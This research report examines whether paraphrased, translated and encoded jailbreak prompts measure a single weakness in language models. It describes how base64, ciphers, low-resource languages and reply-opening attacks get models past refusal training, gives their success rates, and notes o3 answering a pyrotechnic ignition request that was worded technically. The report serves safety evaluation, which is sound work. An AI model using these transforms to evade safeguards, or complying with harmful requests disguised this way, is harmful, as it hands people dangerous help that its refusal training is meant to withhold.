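# Do paraphrased, encoded and translated attack prompts measure the same weakness in language models?

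## Attack prompts, surface transforms and how success is scored

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of writing. Some of what these models learn could help a person do serious harm, so developers train them further to decline certain requests. An attack prompt, or jailbreak, is a message meant to get a model to answer such a request anyway.

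Many attack prompts change only the form of a request, by rewording it, encoding it (in base64, for example), or translating it into another language. A surface transform is a rewrite of this kind that aims to change the form of the request and keep its meaning. Safety testers use the same transforms to measure how well a model resists attacks. They start with a list of base requests, which are harmful requests in plain English, rewrite each one, and count how often the model complies. The counts vary widely between transforms, and it is unclear whether they all measure the same weakness.

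### Why a model refuses one form of a request and answers another

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the two steps OpenAI has used. The model first imitates examples of good replies, and then reinforcement learning rewards it according to whether it refused when it should have. Nothing guarantees that the model's refusals will extend beyond the requests used in training to every form of request it can read.

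Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call the resulting gap "mismatched generalization". A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its refusal training, so it may learn to follow instructions in base64 without having seen a refusal of a base64 request. Their comparison of two OpenAI models fits this account. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions in base64, so the attack did not work on it. The more capable GPT-4 could follow them, and it answered some harmful requests written that way. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because the companies do not disclose their models and training methods.

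A request can also succeed without looking unusual. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 for the same information about remote ignition of a pyrotechnic charge in two ways, both in ordinary English. The model fully answered the version worded like a dry engineering exercise but refused the one that was slightly blunter. The likely explanation is that refusal training had taught the model to look for signs of bad intent, and the technical wording contained fewer of them. This is only one example, but it suggests that reworded and encoded requests may succeed for different reasons.

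OpenAI has since changed its method. For GPT-5, it scored each answer for safety and for helpfulness and used the product of the two scores as the reward, so a seriously harmful answer received no reward even if the question sounded innocent. Yuan and colleagues report that this made answers to ambiguous requests safer. They tested it on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT users, which are quite different from prompts written in ciphers or rare languages.

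### Three families and their borders

Common surface transforms fall into three families. A paraphrase rewords the request in the same language, for example as slang or as a question. A translation puts it into another human language. An encoding changes how the characters are written, ranging from leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits, to base64 and ciphers.

| Transform | The sentence afterwards | What the model needs |
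|---|---|---|
| None | Where is the nearest library? | Ordinary reading |
| Paraphrase | Any idea where I'd find a library round here? | Ordinary reading |
| Translation (French) | Où se trouve la bibliothèque la plus proche ? | Knowledge of French |
| Encoding (leetspeak) | Wh3r3 1s th3 n34r3st l1br4ry? | Recognising words through altered letters |
| Encoding (base64) | V2hlcmUgaXMgdGhlIG5lYXJlc3QgbGlicmFyeT8= | Decoding |

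How hard a prompt is for the model to understand also varies within a family of transforms. Current chatbots understand French easily, but a prompt in a low-resource language, one with little training text, can be much harder.

Leetspeak and misspellings lie between paraphrase and encoding, since a person can read either without a key, and researchers classify them differently. *Jailbroken* sorts transforms by the size of the unit they alter: characters for leetspeak and Morse code, words for synonyms, and the whole prompt for translation. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) lists leetspeak and base64 together as encodings, while *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts misspellings as a writing style, alongside slang. This report treats leetspeak as an encoding, partly because it changes characters but not words and partly for convenience. Because classifications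 differ, two tests that each report a score for "encodings" may have measured rather different things.

Persuasion and role-play prompts are not pure surface transforms, because they add content that was not in the base request. A persuasive prompt gives the model a reason to comply, and a role-play prompt gives it a character or a fictional setting. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, make a similar distinction for prompt injection, a related problem in which an attacker's text overrides an application's instructions. They separate attacks that change how legible the text is to inspection from those that change the reason to comply or the supposed situation. They also placed the categories of 44 earlier schemes on their own axis and found that those schemes sorted attacks by incompatible principles, such as the attacker's goal or the route by which the text arrives.

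Some behavioural evidence supports treating role play separately. On the 32 base requests that Wei and colleagues tested by hand, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers to the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it answered 38% of the requests under the base64 attack. The base64 attack also changed the format of the reply, so it was not a pure surface transform. When the researchers encoded only the request, Claude's rate fell to zero and GPT-4's fell from 34% to 9%. A label such as "base64" in a results table can therefore leave out other changes that the attack makes.

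### From base request to attack success rate

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of the standard test used by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. Testers first give the model the base requests unaltered and grade its replies. They then transform the requests, give them to the same model and compare the two sets of grades. This version covers rewordings and encodings but not attacks in other languages, so its results don't measure how well a model resists translated attacks.

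A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each reply counts as harmful compliance. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts whose replies the judge counts as harmful compliance.

The unaltered run is important because models can answer many of the base requests without any attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 base requests for which the reported success rate with no attack ranged from 31% to 52%, depending on the model. Many of the requests were hardly harmful; one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. When a model answers a transformed version of such a request, the answer is not evidence that the transform worked.

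They also point out that published rates often count something other than attack prompts. Many studies try each base request several times and record a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If *p* is 1% and there are 392 attempts, as one study allowed, this comes to about 98%. Real attempts are less regular, but the effect still appears in practice. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 base requests on a small model, Llama 2-7B, without any transform. None succeeded on a single try, but when the model generated 100 replies to each request, half of the requests had at least one successful reply. So a translation score that takes the best of four languages isn't directly comparable with a paraphrase score from a single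 attempt, even if both are reported as percentages.

### What the judge sees

Early studies mostly used keyword judges, which look for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses one as its primary measure, alongside a model-based judge, for about 215,000 replies. A reply that isn't an error message counts as a successful attack if it is at least ten characters long and contains none of 30 listed phrases. The method is free and perfectly repeatable, but it can count a harmless reply as a successful attack because the reply doesn't contain a refusal.

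Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge around usefulness instead. A language model reads the base request and the reply and fills in a short rubric:

score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c*) / 2

Here *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while *s* and *c* are ratings from 0 to 1 of how specific and how convincing the reply is. A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that is neither specific nor convincing. Wei and colleagues used a third approach, with a separate class for unclear outcomes. The same reply can get quite different results under the three approaches.

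| Reply | Keyword judge | Souly and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Safe | Zero | Refusal |
| Nonsense | Success | Zero | Unclear |
| The request, translated back into English | Success | Zero or close to it | Unclear |
| On topic but useless | Success | Low | Success |
| Specific and convincing | Success | High | Success |

The measured success rate of a translation attack can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 base requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and tested three small models. A keyword judge gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight attacks in the study, while a judge following the StrongREJECT rubric gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody has validated the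 rubric judge on these replies, so the 2.7% should not be taken as exact, but the hand reading also suggests that the keyword judge overstated the attack's success. Souly and colleagues had earlier found a similar discrepancy when they tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text.

The problem also arises without translation. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used 330 replies from GPT-4o mini. None was a refusal, but human labellers had marked only 73 as successful attacks. Model-based judges do better than keyword matching, though perhaps by less than their users hope. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the judge on 1,437. Their standard was generous, since even faulty instructions counted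 as harmful if the model was plainly trying to comply. The audit covered only flagged replies, so it does not measure how many harmful ones the judge missed.

Errors of this sort would do less damage if they fell evenly on every transform. Suppose that the true success rate is α, and that the judge catches a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures. The rate that Chouldechova and colleagues would expect the tester to report is then

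*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Suppose two transforms each succeed half the time. If the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes for one transform (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3), the reported rate is 60%. If it counts 76% and 16% for the other (*t* = 0.76, *f* = 0.16), the reported rate is 46%. The judge's errors cause the whole 14-point gap, even though it is 80% accurate in both cases. This is why MLCommons (2026) wants testers to check judges separately for each family of attacks. Few of the available checks do this. For instance, the human-labelled replies in Mu's comparison of judges are all in English.

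Careful judges can pose another problem, because they count several kinds of reply as "safe". In *Jailbroken*, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of base64-encoded requests, refused 6% and gave unclear replies to the other 91%. With only two categories, the model would score as 97% safe despite refusing so few requests. SORRY-Bench likewise counts nonsense as refusal. This is reasonable for measuring harm done today, but misleading as a measure of whether the model would refuse a request it had understood.

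### One number from a dozen scores

Most readers of a safety report see only a summary figure. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes one such figure, the "Resilience Gap", which is the difference between a model's safety grade on ordinary prompts and its grade under a suite of attacks that includes role play, misdirection and encoding. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them did worse under attack. Its white paper gives the gap overall and for each type of hazard.

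An average attack success rate can hide large differences between transforms. If the average over twelve transforms is 20%, all twelve may have succeeded on about a fifth of requests, or four may have succeeded on 60% while the other eight failed completely. In the second case, an attacker who knows which four to use would succeed three times as often as the average suggests. Real results can be nearly as uneven. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, eight attacks on Qwen3-8B had an average success rate of about 23% under the rubric judge, with individual scores between 0 and 50%.

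What the average score measures depends on what causes the individual scores. Under the one-factor hypothesis, the scores rise and fall together across models because each transform imperfectly measures the same weakness. Averaging would then cancel some of the error. If the scores reflect several unrelated weaknesses, the average depends as much on the tester's choice of transforms as on the model, and adding three more ciphers to the suite would change the result even if the model stayed the same.

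## What it would mean for the transforms to measure one thing

Suppose a tester scores sixty language models on slang, French and leetspeak versions of the same base requests. Under the one-factor hypothesis, models that do badly on slang should tend to do badly on French and leetspeak too. The hypothesis also has a mathematical form, which makes this prediction much more exact.

### The one-factor model

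The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the one-factor model in 1904, in work on intelligence tests. A factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the way several scores rise and fall together. Here the test-takers are language models and the scores are attack success rates, rescaled so that each transform has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A language model's score on transform i is then

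score_i = L_i × F + e_i

F is the language model's standing on the factor, and the loading L_i is how strongly the factor is linked to the score on transform i. The term e_i contains everything that affects only that score, including noise. The e terms must be unrelated to F and to one another. Among language models with the same F, a high slang score therefore does not help predict the French score. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) calls this condition local independence. Two scores can correlate only through F, and the correlation of scores i and j is L_i × L_j.

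If the loadings are 0.9 for slang, 0.8 for French and 0.7 for leetspeak, slang and French should correlate at 0.72, slang and leetspeak at 0.63, and French and leetspeak at 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of a score's variation that comes from the factor, which is 81% for slang and 49% for leetspeak. So the one-factor hypothesis could be true even if about half of the variation in leetspeak scores had nothing to do with the shared weakness.

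Three transforms are too few to test the hypothesis properly. Three correlations are just enough to solve for three loadings (the squared loading of slang, for example, is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81), and unless the solution is impossible, such as a loading above 1, nothing is left over that could contradict it. A fourth transform changes this. If Morse code has a loading of 0.6, its correlations with the other three are 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. There are three ways to sort four transforms into two pairs, and under the one-factor model the product of the two correlations is the same each time:

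0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 ≈ 0.30

Suppose two paraphrases correlate at 0.7 with each other, two ciphers also correlate at 0.7, and every paraphrase correlates with every cipher at 0.2. The products are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.04, which no single factor could produce. A tester who checked only whether the scores rise and fall together would miss the problem, because all the correlations are positive.

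Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied the same mathematics, allowing for several factors, to 60 language models and 44 tests of ability. They chose eight factors using conventional cut-offs and do not claim that eight is the only correct number. Similar-looking tests sometimes fell under different factors. GPQA and TriviaQA, both question-answering tests, did so apparently because GPQA requires graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA requires finding evidence in a text. The study did not cover attacks, but its result is a reason not to assume that two transforms measure the same weakness just because both look like codes.

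### Effects and ingredients

Even a perfect fit would not show what the factor is. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the problem with a set of mediocre thermometers. Their readings rise and fall together across different places because temperature causes them all, so the factor is temperature. Such scores are reflective, meaning that the indicators are effects of one cause. An economic index also summarises many figures in one number, but it does not cause them. Scores like this are formative, meaning that the indicators together make up the thing measured. Socioeconomic status is the usual example in psychology, since a raise in salary changes a person's status rather than resulting from that change.

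Attack success rates could be reflective or formative indicators. If they are reflective, refusal training has left a general weakness, and each transform measures it with more or less accuracy. A tester could then drop one cipher and lose only some precision. If they are formative, "vulnerability to surface transforms" is a name for a collection of separate gaps. The scores then need not correlate, and dropping translation would change what the total means. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, makes both points about formative indicators in general. A formative total can still be useful, for instance to a company that wants to know how exposed its chatbot is overall.

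Correlations alone cannot show which reading is right. Van der Maas and colleagues describe two other explanations for the positive correlations that Spearman attributed to one factor. In the "sampling" account, any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, but no single process has to be involved in all the tests. In the "mutualism" account, separate abilities help one another grow. In its simplest version, where every ability helps every other equally, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

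Sampling is easy to imagine for surface transforms. Slang and leetspeak may both depend on how well a model recognises a dangerous topic, while leetspeak and base64 may both depend on how well it decodes. The common factor could also be the developer's effort. A developer that spends heavily on safety may train its models separately against slang, French and ciphers. Its models would then score lower on every transform than a careless developer's, even though each weakness had to be fixed separately.

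Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set a stricter standard in *The concept of validity*. They hold that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They conclude that validation should study how the attribute produces the score, not just how scores correlate with one another. To claim that slang, French and base64 measure one weakness, a tester would therefore have to identify a property of the models and show that changing it changes all three scores.

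Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this standard to HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They found that a single dimension did not account for the answers of 81 models, although the tendency to refuse harmful requests had seemed a good candidate for a single attribute because an identifiable kind of training produces it. Scores on direct requests and on requests set in a longer context correlated at 0.785, so scores can correlate at nearly 0.8 even when more than one dimension underlies them. The test used different requests rather than different forms of the same request, so it does not settle whether the transforms measure one thing.

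A high correlation also means little without something to compare it with. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 53 models on 56 tests of capability and safety. Tests of supposedly different abilities often ranked the models as similarly as tests of the same ability did. One accuracy score from a test of social bias agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. So if slang and base64 scores correlate at 0.6, the tester should also check how strongly each correlates with, say, a mathematics test. If that figure is 0.6 too, general ability may explain the agreement.

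### Two ways for refusal training to fail

The best-known alternative to a single weakness is Wei and colleagues' proposal that there are two. The first is mismatched generalization, the gap between what a model can read and what its refusal training covers. The second is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attack can make these aims conflict. Wei and colleagues tested one attack that tells the model to begin its reply with words that are unlikely to precede a refusal. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the base requests under this attack, but with 6% when the researchers replaced the prescribed opening with a plain greeting.

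Encodings and translations fall under mismatched generalization. Role play and most persuasion fall under competing objectives, because they add content to the request that conflicts with refusing it.

Paraphrase is harder to classify. Wei and colleagues list replacing sensitive words with synonyms under mismatched generalization, which makes sense if a model has learned to refuse particular words. But refusal training presumably contains more ordinary English than anything else, so an ordinary English question is hardly unfamiliar. If every wording that a model fails to refuse counts as outside its training, the explanation becomes circular. Competing objectives is no better an explanation, because a pure paraphrase adds no instruction that conflicts with refusal. In the case of o3 and the pyrotechnic charge, the model seems to have understood the request but misjudged the intent behind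 it, which is arguably a third kind of failure.

A single attack can also involve both of the failures Wei and colleagues describe. They find that base64 attacks are stronger when they also ask for an encoded reply, and they attribute this to the opening of the reply, which helps to determine whether the model refuses. The attack that prescribes the reply's opening works in the same way. The label "base64" would then cover both mismatched generalization, from the encoded prompt, and competing objectives, from the request for an encoded reply.

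Mismatched generalization also need not be one weakness. It is a kind of gap, and a model could have many of them. Refusal training in Zulu, for example, might not help a model refuse requests in Morse code. The two-failure account is therefore compatible with two factors, with a separate factor for each family of transforms, or with nearly as many factors as transforms.

The account does predict that models can get better on one kind of attack and worse on another. Wei and colleagues found this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A popular role-play attack succeeded on 97% of base requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% against GPT-4, but the base64 attack was more successful against GPT-4. These are only two models, and they differ in more than ability. The base64 attack's low success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo is also not evidence that the model would have refused the requests, since it could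 not read them.

### Three stages of a successful attack

To separate reading from refusing, it helps to split an attack into stages. The model has to understand the transformed request, then not refuse it, and then produce something useful. The attack success rate is the product of three probabilities:

success = P(understood) × P(not refused, given understood) × P(useful, given not refused)

A model might understand a cipher 10% of the time, comply with 80% of the requests it understands, and give useful replies in 90% of those cases. The cipher's success rate would be 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 0.07. If the model understood a paraphrase 95% of the time but complied with only 10% of the requests it understood, with replies of the same quality, the paraphrase's success rate would be 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90, or about 0.09. The two scores are nearly equal, but the model refuses 90% of the paraphrased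 requests it understands and only 20% of the enciphered ones. If it learned to read the cipher reliably, the cipher's score could rise about tenfold with no change in how often the model refuses requests it understands.

Something like this appears in the hand-labelled results of Wei and colleagues. GPT-4 complied with 5 of 32 requests written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and with 5 of 32 written without vowels. It refused 26 of the requests without vowels and gave 1 unclear reply, but refused only 7 of the ROT13 requests and gave 20 unclear replies. Without the unclear replies, the compliance rates are 42% for ROT13 and 16% for requests without vowels. These rates estimate the second stage only roughly, since "unclear" covers off-topic replies as well as failures to understand, and a model can refuse a text it cannot read. The labels also ignore the quality of the answers,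 so they don't measure the third stage.

The stages also matter for correlations. Imagine three language models that understand all slang and give useful answers 90% of the time when they do not refuse. Each model is equally willing to comply with cipher and slang requests that it understands.

| Model | Not refused, given understood (slang and cipher) | Cipher understood | Slang score | Cipher score |
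|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The slang scores fall from A to C while the cipher scores rise, even though both reflect the same weakness in refusal. This is because the models that refuse more reliably also happen to be better at reading the cipher. A tester with only the last two columns would find a strong negative correlation and probably conclude, wrongly, that slang and the cipher expose different weaknesses.

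Comprehension can also make separate weaknesses look like one. A model that can decode one cipher can often decode others, so scores on several ciphers may correlate strongly because of decoding ability, even if refusal fails differently on each.

### Three senses of "same"

Saying that two transforms measure the same weakness can mean that the same models fail under both, that the same requests succeed under both, or that both work through the same internal cause. Each of these claims can be true without the others, though people easily confuse them.

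Suppose slang prompts succeed mostly on questions about fraud, and French prompts mostly on questions about weapons. If developers who train thoroughly against slang also train thoroughly in French, the models will rank in the same order on both transforms, even though hardly any base request succeeds in both forms.

Transforms can also agree on which requests succeed most easily but disagree on which model is more vulnerable. Suppose 100 base requests are ordered from mild to severe, and every transform works on the mildest ones first. Model A answers the first 40 in slang and the first 10 in French, while model B answers the first 10 in slang and the first 40 in French. In each model, every request that succeeds under the less effective transform also succeeds under the more effective one, yet A looks worse than B on slang and better on French.

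Two transforms can exploit the same internal weakness and still give different results. The three models in the table above share one weakness across slang and cipher, yet their rankings reverse. The requests each transform succeeds on could also differ, for instance if a model decodes short ciphers correctly but makes mistakes in long ones. Different causes can also produce identical results. Leetspeak might keep a model from noticing that a request is dangerous, while a paraphrase might let it notice the danger but make the person asking look like a professional. If both work best on mild requests and careless developers guard against neither, the same models will fail on the same requests for different reasons.

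Psychologists have long argued about whether causes within a person can be inferred from differences between people. Borsboom and colleagues ask whether Einstein's intelligence caused his answers on an intelligence test. A factor model fitted to many people shows at most that people with more of the factor tend to score higher. It does not describe how any one person arrives at an answer, and a model that fits a population need not fit most of its members. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) likewise warns that, for AI, a loading is an association within a fitted statistical model, and that evidence about an internal mechanism has to come from elsewhere.

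Borsboom and colleagues point out that differences in height work the same way within one person as between people. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Nobody can give Einstein a different level of intelligence and repeat the test, but researchers can do something close to this with language models. They can train a model to refuse reworded requests and see whether it also refuses encoded ones, or alter its internal activity directly. These experiments provide a kind of evidence about the internal cause that correlations cannot.

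### How noise hides a shared weakness

Measured correlations are usually too low, because the scores contain random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between models, with 1 meaning no error. If the errors in two scores are independent, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score i × reliability of score j)

Suppose the true rates for a paraphrase and a cipher have a correlation of 0.9, and the measured scores have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The measured correlation would be 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.57, which badly understates the relationship. Squaring the correlations shows that the measured scores share only about a third of their variation, while the true rates share 81%.

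A reliability of 0.5 is not unusual for a short test. Suppose the true success rates of a group of models average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 50 base requests, one attempt at each and a perfect judge, chance alone adds an error of about 5.6 points if the attempts behave like independent draws, so the reliability is about 0.44. With 500 requests it would be about 0.89.

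Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. On three of the four relevant datasets that Stewart and colleagues considered, nearly every model passed nearly every item, and average pass rates were 92% to 94%. When a transform almost always fails or almost always succeeds, the models' scores have little real variation for another score to correlate with, so a correlation near zero may reflect the test rather than the models.

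A tester can correct for noise by dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, which turns 0.57 back into 0.9. To estimate reliability, the tester can split the base requests in half, compare the models' scores on the two halves, and adjust for each half being shorter than the full list. But the correction works only for independent errors, and some errors are shared. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. If Claude 2.1 replied this way under every transform, the mistake would raise all of its scores together and look like a shared weakness. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of comprehension, because models really do differ in it and adding more requests wouldn't change that.

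### What each hypothesis predicts

Three hypotheses remain. All the transforms may expose one weakness. They may expose several, divided by failure mode, by family or more finely. Or refusal may fail in the same way under every transform, while models differ in how well they read the transformed text. The one-factor model itself predicts only correlations across models. The other predictions in its column also require Borsboom's condition that the weakness exists inside the models and causes the scores. All the predictions assume that the tester has dealt with noise and judging errors.

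| Evidence | One weakness | Several weaknesses | One weakness, unequal comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations across models | Positive throughout, in the pattern that one set of loadings implies | Strong among transforms that share a weakness, weaker between the groups | Weak or negative between easy and hard-to-read transforms |
| Overlap across requests | Largely the same requests succeed, though some transforms reach further | Different requests succeed under different groups of transforms | Strong overlap among requests that the model understands in both forms |
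| Tests of comprehension | Allowing for comprehension changes little | Differences between the groups remain after allowing for it | Most differences disappear after allowing for it |
| Internal activity | Successful attacks disturb the same process | Successful attacks disturb different processes | The same process fails whenever the model understands the text |
| Trials of defences | Training against one transform protects against all | Protection stops at the edge of the group | Protection extends to every transform the model can read |

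## Do models that fail one transform also fail the others?

Testing the one-factor hypothesis requires results for many models on many transforms, with the same base requests and the same judge throughout. Few researchers have published such a table. The most useful is in SORRY-Bench (Xie et al., 2024), which covers paraphrases, translations and encodings together. Its models are too old to show how well current chatbots resist attack, but it is a good worked example.

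### Eight models and fourteen transforms

SORRY-Bench contains 440 base requests, ten for each of 44 topics that range from fraud to legal advice. Xie and colleagues rewrote each request in 20 ways, producing 8,800 more prompts. They ran 56 models on the base requests but only eight on the rewritten ones because of computing costs. They judged the replies with a small language model they had trained on human labels. On replies to both base and rewritten requests, its agreement with people was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

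Fourteen of the 20 rewritings are surface transforms. The other six, role play and five persuasion techniques, add content to the request. Role play alone raised one model's success rate by 30 percentage points and lowered another's by 4, so including it among the paraphrases would make the comparison harder to interpret.

The 14 transforms fall into four groups. There are five paraphrases (questions, slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms and misspellings), two translations into languages with plenty of training text (Chinese and French), three translations into low-resource languages (Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi), and four encodings (ASCII codes, Morse code and two letter-substitution ciphers, Caesar and Atbash). The published table gives each rewriting as a change from the model's base rate, meaning its rate on the unaltered requests. Adding the changes back and averaging within each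 group gives these attack success rates, in percent:

| Model | Base requests | Paraphrases | Chinese and French | Low-resource languages | Encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 40.4 | 32.0 | 29.0 | 24.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 37.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 54.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 62.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | 22.0 | 28.5 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
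| Vicuna 7B | 35 | 34.6 | 46.0 | 12.0 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 65.8 | 72.0 | 22.0 | 0.5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 28.7 | 0.3 |

Paraphrasing changed the rates little on average, and only GPT-4o's moved by more than six points. The low-resource languages had far larger effects, raising Gemma's rate by 57 points and lowering Mistral's by 45. With encodings, every model's rate except GPT-4o's fell almost to zero.

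### How far the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two transforms put the models in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

For paraphrases and the Chinese and French translations, the squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/504, or about 0.88. The same calculation for every pair of groups gives:

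| | Chinese and French | Low-resource languages | Encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 0.88 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Chinese and French | | −0.64 | −0.07 |
| Low-resource languages | | | −0.26 |

With eight unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation further from zero than about 0.74 less than one time in twenty. Only the 0.88 correlation exceeds that threshold. The other five are too imprecise to show much. A measured correlation of zero from eight models is compatible with true values from roughly −0.7 to 0.7.

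The 0.88 figure also changes fairly little with the choice of paraphrases. Misspellings were counted as paraphrases but could as easily count as an encoding, and leaving them out lowers the figure only to 0.83.

Two of the paraphrases, questions and technical terms, correlate at 0.88 with each other, which is no higher than the correlation between paraphrases and the two easy languages. French and Chinese correlate at 0.95, and all eight models rank in exactly the same order on Malayalam and Tamil. The low-resource languages therefore seem to measure something in common that French and Chinese do not, even though all five are translations. On this evidence, a single score for "translation" would average two different things, whereas slang and French could share a score without much loss of information.

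The negative correlations for low-resource languages depend heavily on Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat, which comply less in those languages than in English, probably because they process them poorly. Without these three models, the correlation between paraphrases and low-resource languages goes from −0.45 to 0.0. The −0.45 is uncertain because GPT-4o and OpenChat almost tie in the low-resource languages (29.0% and 28.7%). Rounding in the published figures could have reversed their order, and the opposite order would give −0.38. The 0.0 is also uncertain because, with only five models left, nothing short of a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the rankings would be distinguishable from chance.

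Among those five models, Gemma and GPT-4o provide the clearest evidence in the table that a model can be weak against one transform without being weak against another, though they are only one pair. Gemma was the second-strictest of the eight models on paraphrases but the most compliant in the low-resource languages, where it answered 75% of requests. GPT-4o answered more paraphrased requests than Gemma did, but only 29% of those in low-resource languages. Poor comprehension cannot explain Gemma's 75%, since a model has to understand a request to give an answer that the judge accepts. If the judge was about as accurate on these replies as on others, Gemma had a weakness in low-resource languages that could not be predicted from its paraphrase score.

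The encoding correlations are almost uninformative. Every model except GPT-4o scores between 0 and 2.5%, and the published figures are rounded to whole percentage points, so the order of these models is mostly noise. GPT-4o's score of 24.5% is an average of 46% for the Caesar cipher, 42% for ASCII codes, 10% for Morse code and 0% for Atbash.

### Most of the agreement is there before any rewriting

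The correlation of 0.88 does not by itself show that paraphrases and easy translations measure one weakness, because the models already differed on the unaltered requests, from 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 68% for OpenChat. These base rates correlate at 0.96 with the paraphrase scores and at 0.95 with the Chinese and French scores, so a tester could have predicted both rankings very well from the unaltered requests alone.

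The base rates also reflect what developers intend. Most of the 56 models readily gave legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every such request. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult topics, which OpenAI's published guidelines allowed, whereas earlier GPT models had refused most of them. A model whose developer permits legal advice will give it in English, slang and French, so its scores under the three forms will agree because of a policy rather than a weakness.

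One way to remove these differences is to correlate the changes from the base rate instead of the rates themselves. The correlation between paraphrases and the Chinese and French translations then drops from 0.88 to −0.14, and the correlation between paraphrases and low-resource languages rises from −0.45 to 0.57, but neither new figure differs reliably from zero. Changes are also hard to compare across models, because a model that already answers 67% of the base requests has less room to rise than one that answers 18%. In addition, any error in a base rate affects both changes in the same direction, which pushes their correlation upwards.

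Which version is right depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone deciding which chatbot to deploy may care about the whole rate, and for that a paraphrase score and a French score are nearly interchangeable. Someone asking whether the transforms exploit the same gap in refusal training needs to know how much each one adds to the base rate, and that can't be determined usefully from eight models.

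### Newer tables

Several 2026 studies compare newer models, but none repeats the SORRY-Bench calculation on pure paraphrases, translations and encodings across many models.

The narrowest is *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which compares translated requests with paraphrases of them in the same 44 languages. Paraphrases succeeded slightly more often against each of four models, and the order of the models was the same on both:

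| Model | Translation | Paraphrase in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.3% | 11.2% |

This result agrees with the strong correlation in SORRY-Bench but only weakly supports it. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24. Both versions of each request are also in the same language, so a model that is generally less safe in Tamil would do badly on both.

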